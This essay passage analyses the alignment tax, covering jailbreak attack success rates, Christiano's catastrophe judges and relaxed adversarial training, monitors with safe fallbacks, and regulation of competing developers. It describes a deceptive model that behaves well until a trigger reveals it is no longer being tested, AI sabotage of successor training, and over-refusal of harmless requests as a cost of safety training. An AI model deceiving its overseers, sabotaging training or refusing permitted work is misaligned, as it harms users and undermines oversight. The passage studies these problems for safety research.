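These experiments mostly measure how much performance a model loses in becoming safer on average. They score safety as the share of harmful answers on a fixed list of prompts, or the share of misaligned choices in a fixed set of scenarios. A worst-case guarantee would also have to cover the inputs an attacker finds by searching for the model's weaknesses.

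The two measures can give very different results for the same model. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B complied with 7.5% of the HarmBench requests in Niu and colleagues' tests. In the adversarial training experiments by Hu, Akhondzadeh and their colleagues, every request they tried against that model succeeded with at least one of several attacks. Lowering the first figure to 0.2% with little loss of ability is an improvement, but it gives little indication of how much ability the model would lose if the second were lowered.

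Sun and colleagues tried one attack that searches for a successful prompt. It succeeded 82% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 32% of the time after imitation training. Projection kept the IFEval score within 1.3 points of the original, so the tax was small by that measure, but the attack still succeeded 26% of the time.

A large alignment tax doesn't mean that a model has become robust. When Huang and colleagues trained LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, an older method called SafeRLHF lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.4% to 51.7% and raised its compliance with HarmBench requests to 41.3%. They ran SafeRLHF as a rival to their own method, and better tuning might have improved its results.

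Adversarial training with self-distillation had the opposite result on the same model. Attacks succeeded far less often, while MMLU accuracy barely changed and most of the performance loss came from refusing harmless requests. A drop in test scores is therefore a poor guide to how much robustness the training added.

Projection can limit forgetting because some parameter changes make a model safer without affecting its ordinary answers. It can't resolve a conflict between the two objectives. Suppose a guarantee requires a model to refuse every request in a set, including a question that nurses often ask for good reasons. No parameter change can make the model both refuse and answer that question. If a developer completely protected the model's answers to such questions, projection would remove every part of the safety update that changed them, and the model would still answer.

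## Does a worst-case guarantee imply a large alignment tax?

Robust image classifiers lose accuracy, and robustly trained language models refuse harmless requests. A pessimist can argue from results like these that developers won't release safe AI systems even if they know how to build them. The argument has three premises:

1. Powerful AI systems need worst-case guarantees, because a single failure could be catastrophic.
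2. Such guarantees cost a large share of ordinary performance.
3. Developers who compete with each other will not accept that loss.

If all three are true, the systems that people use will lack the guarantees they need. But there are serious objections to each premise.

### When one failure is too many

Christiano argues that good average performance in training isn't enough, because a powerful system that fails may do irreversible harm before anyone can correct it. He has called the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible.

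Navaie (2026) makes a similar case in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* by comparing AI with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose that number for AI, because nobody has the failure statistics to support it. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests could fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system.

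How much a guarantee is needed depends on how much harm one decision can do. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then let the model make mistakes and retrain it on them. Suppose the model makes T decisions, each decision can lose at most ρ, and k decisions pass before the model has learned from the latest data. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant times

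$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, the bound is about 10,000 (ignoring the constant), or 1% of the million units at stake. If a single decision could lose the whole million, the bound would be 10 billion, which is more than the total at stake and so guarantees nothing. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

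Many uses of AI are low-stakes, and developers can make others low-stakes by limiting what a system may do without approval. Those limits can make the system less useful, so they may bring back part of the tax. Christiano also warns that harm could build up through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

People can disagree about which situations are low-stakes. Some researchers consider it low-stakes to have AI systems do alignment research inside a well-secured laboratory. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, lists wide use of AI inside AI companies as an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, because these systems might manipulate the training of their successors.

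Ordinary testing can replace a worst-case guarantee if the tests resemble real use closely enough. Evan Hubinger gives a simple model of this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in n independent trials, it will face m more of the same kind, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in use is then

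$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million successful trials, the chance of a failure in the next million is 50%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 million successful trials. If people could recover from one failure but not a second, the same 99 million trials would lower the risk of disaster to about 0.01%, the square of 1%. Making failures recoverable can therefore reduce risk more than a lot of extra testing.

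This calculation does not apply to an attacker who chooses the inputs, or to a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. It may also matter which system fails. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the most worrying weaknesses are in the helper models that train or check a main system. If the main system learns to exploit a flawed reward model, it can end up misaligned. FAR.AI considers a main system that is aligned but open to attack less dangerous. This suggests putting the most effort into making the helper models robust, and customers may never use those models directly.

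### Excluding catastrophes instead of errors

A robust image classifier has to label every altered version of an image correctly. Christiano asks for much less. The model must do well on average and always behave acceptably, where honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. In *Learning with catastrophes*, a 2016 post, the goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. FAR.AI's standard is also lenient, since it tolerates attackers who can permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade.

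Suppose a developer adds a monitor that switches the model to a safe fallback, such as declining the task or passing it to a person, whenever the next action might be catastrophic. Suppose also that the monitor wrongly triggers on 0.5% of legitimate tasks. The model performs the other 99.5% as well as before, so even if the fallback is worth nothing, the developer loses only the value of the tasks that wrongly triggered it. If all tasks are equally valuable, the loss is at most 0.5% of the total.

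A rate this low is realistic for some narrow harms. Anthropic's latest weapons filter refused about 0.05% of real traffic, a tenth of the rate in the example. But the loss grows if false alarms fall on the most valuable tasks. At the example's 0.5% rate, the loss is 10% if the affected tasks are worth 20 times the average. Long tasks are also a problem if the monitor checks every step, because an agent that takes 200 steps, with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each, would be interrupted at least once in 63% of its tasks. Pausing briefly for human approval might be acceptable at that rate, but abandoning the task would not be.

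The example also assumes that the monitor catches every catastrophic action and that the fallback is always safe. A developer can count false alarms in ordinary traffic, but real catastrophes are too rare to show how many the monitor would miss. Making the monitor more cautious to compensate produces more false alarms. And some tasks, such as driving a car at speed, have no safe way to stop.

### Specifying what counts as catastrophic

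To verify that a model never does something, a developer must first specify the behavior to rule out. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's proposals, said this problem alone seemed to be a deal-breaker for verification, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. "Never cause a catastrophe" is too vague, because verification requires a test that can be applied to any action in any situation.

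*Learning with catastrophes* replaces the written definition with a judge. During training, the judge reads a record of what the system observed and did, and decides whether it was catastrophic. A record should count as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope with them. The judge might be a person at first. A more powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained.

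The judge has to decide whether the system's own decision was at fault, which is harder than recognising damage. As a commenter on *Learning with catastrophes* pointed out, if the environment can do anything, it can produce a disaster whatever the system does, so no policy would be safe if a bad outcome alone were the test.

Christiano also suggested using a slow, reliable model as the specification and verifying a faster model against it. Shah replied that this seems possible in theory but would take a lot of computation, because most verification methods query the specification many times. Christiano answered that the overhead might still be small if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the main task uses nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the overhead was not a clear obstacle. Neither had measurements, and the overhead probably differs between safety properties.

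A vague specification can reduce performance even when verification takes few resources. If a developer can't specify exactly which behavior is unacceptable, the safe choice is to forbid everything that might be, which is another form of conservatism. For example, a rule against helping with weapons might block help with ordinary chemistry.

### Relaxed adversarial training

A judge can only assess behaviour it sees. *Learning with catastrophes* describes an ideal procedure that searches every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever the system acts catastrophically in one of them, the procedure adds that case to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. A competent learner eventually stops failing, but the search would take far too long to finish. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word requests.

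Ordinary adversarial training replaces this search with an adversary that looks for failures, but the adversary can miss failures even when it knows roughly what they look like. In Christiano's example, a deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. Seeing them would show the model that it is no longer in training. The adversary can't write such an input without factoring the number, but the factors might well appear after the model is in use.

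Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input that would make the model fail, instead of producing one. The description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano requires that it still be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input the adversary may use, and easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad model would fail.

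Hubinger adds probabilities, so that unlikely situations count for less. If α is a description, the estimated chance of unacceptable behaviour in use is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

Training penalises the model by the probability that an input fits the adversary's description, multiplied by the probability that the model misbehaves on such an input. If one input in 10,000 would contain the factors and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.00009. If both probabilities are correct, the penalty never exceeds the true chance of failure, and it equals that chance when the description covers every failure. A low penalty can therefore be misleading if the adversary has missed the right description.

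The overseer also has to estimate the probabilities. Hubinger gives this role to an amplified version of the model, such as a person working with many copies of it. Nobody can run the model on factors that nobody knows, so the overseer has to infer what the model would do by inspecting its internal workings. Hubinger concludes that the method depends above all on transparency, because it requires a model that performs competitively and that the overseer can understand well enough to trust.

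If such models are less capable than opaque ones, there is still an alignment tax, because developers are limited in which models they can use. Hubinger's post doesn't report training any models, so it doesn't estimate how much capability would be lost. Christiano also warns that repeated training against transparency tools might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

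Latent adversarial training is a practical method related to this idea, because its adversary changes the model's internal activations directly and doesn't need to find an input that would produce them. In Coalson and Hong's tests, its main drawback was that models refused harmless requests. Some of the altered activations may not match any real input, so giving the adversary more freedom can also make training more conservative.

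### Counting safe policies

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety is out of reach because perfectly safe policies are a vanishing fraction of all policies. One of the theorems supposes that a system could have any of N behaviours and that exactly one is safe, so the safe fraction is 1/N. A system that answers yes or no to inputs of m binary digits has 2^m possible inputs and therefore

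$$2^{2^m}$$

possible behaviours. For m = 4, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536. For m = 10, it is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only one behaviour is safe. Under Christiano's standard, any behaviour that avoids catastrophe is acceptable, including many useless ones. With m = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. If only three of them have a forbidden answer, one policy in eight is safe, but if 300 do, the fraction falls to about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

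A more basic objection is that a count that weights all policies equally is weak evidence about the ones that training produces. Accurate classifiers are also extremely rare. If someone labeled 10,000 test images of handwritten digits at random, choosing from ten labels, the chance of getting at least 99% right would be below 1 in 10⁹⁶⁰⁰. Ordinary training reaches 99.5% because it doesn't pick policies at random. Yao's count doesn't give the relevant number, which is the chance that a particular training method produces a safe policy.

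Yao can reply that a model gets constant feedback about digits during training and hardly any about rare disasters. This difficulty is real, and it is why Christiano wants an adversary to find dangerous cases before they occur. But even without direct feedback, a model's behaviour on a new input depends on what it learned from other inputs. Researchers have to test how well safe behaviour carries over to new inputs, because they can't work it out by counting.

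Another theorem states that the robustly safe settings of a network with ReLU units have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all settings. The theorem as stated has a simple counterexample, a network that outputs w·ReLU(x) + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, where an output above 1 counts as unsafe. If w and b are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.8, and small changes to the input don't make it unsafe. These settings form a square with an area of 0.64, so the safe set has positive measure. Yao's proof sketch shows that a small change can make a policy unsafe if it is already on the boundary between safe and unsafe policies, but most safe policies may be far from that boundary.

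In Yao's simulation, safe policies were rare but not impossible to find. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%, so random sampling would find one after about 270 attempts on average. A 1% chance of catastrophe would be far too high, but a developer would also have much better search methods than random sampling.

Yao also proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every policy. For small networks, certified training partly avoids this problem by making them easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. How much they lose depends on how well the best verifiable model performs, not on the number of unsafe alternatives.

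### Whether competing developers will pay

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a rival, so even a small price difference could matter over time. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with strict safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses, and more people adopted rivals with fewer restrictions. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in adoption.

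Developers can afford a much larger tax on systems they don't sell. Suppose automated alignment research for a new model would cost 1% as much as developing the model. A 1,000% tax on that research would add 10% of the development cost, for a total of 11%. Leike thinks models doing such research could be 10 or even 100 times as expensive to run and still be worth using. At 100 times, though, the research in this example would cost as much as developing the new model.

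Some safety work pays for itself. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, so the company had a commercial reason to align it. Work that makes a model more accurate or easier to check can also give a company a commercial reason to do it. That reason is weaker for work that prevents rare catastrophes. A customer notices better answers every day but may never notice that a model has avoided a disaster, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who never bought the product.

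Companies have still adopted some protections of this kind despite the cost. Anthropic introduced classifiers against chemical and biological weapons under its 2023 policy, and says it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built similar classifiers. Companies can therefore accept some safety costs despite competition, especially when the measure barely affects ordinary users.

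A pause would put a developer at a far greater disadvantage. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

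Anthropic kept some conditional commitments in version 3.0 of its policy. It would delay development if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. It would also delay if all its leading competitors had strong safety measures and its own were worse. Neither condition requires it to fall behind a less careful rival. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.3 took effect on May 26.

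This is good evidence that competition makes a company less willing to accept an alignment tax, because Anthropic gives that as its reason, but it is poor evidence that worst-case training greatly reduces accuracy. Anthropic also cited slow government action and uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds. Its example of a requirement that one company might be unable to meet was protection against the most capable state hackers, a computer security problem that would exist even if robust training did not reduce accuracy at all.

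### Rules that impose the cost on everyone

If a law makes every developer accept the same 10% loss, customers can't avoid it by switching to a rival. Customers and investors still bear the loss, but a careful developer no longer loses business by accepting it. Leike's warning about competitive markets applies only when nobody enforces a universal standard. Anthropic likewise says that outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that the rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

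A law could also limit the pace of development. For example, it could make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and require risk assessments and outside testing in the meantime.

The alignment tax of such a wait is delay. If each generation of models otherwise took a year, waiting 60 to 90 days would add 16% to 25% to that time, well below the 50% that Yudkowsky expected a careful project to need in most cases. If AI research sped up until a generation took only 90 days, the same wait would add 67% to 100%. A fixed wait therefore adds proportionally more time when progress is fastest, which is also when people have the least time to find problems. The wait gives developers and outside testers time to look for failures before the model influences its successor, but it does not guarantee that the model is safe.

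A rule has this effect only on the developers it covers. A rival abroad that is six months behind and ignores the rule could gain two to three months with each generation of models and catch up after two or three generations. An international agreement would prevent this but may come slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

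Rules can also protect established companies from competition. A large company can spread the cost of audits and a two-month wait over more revenue than a small one can. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce this advantage and confine the cost to the models where one failure could do the most harm.
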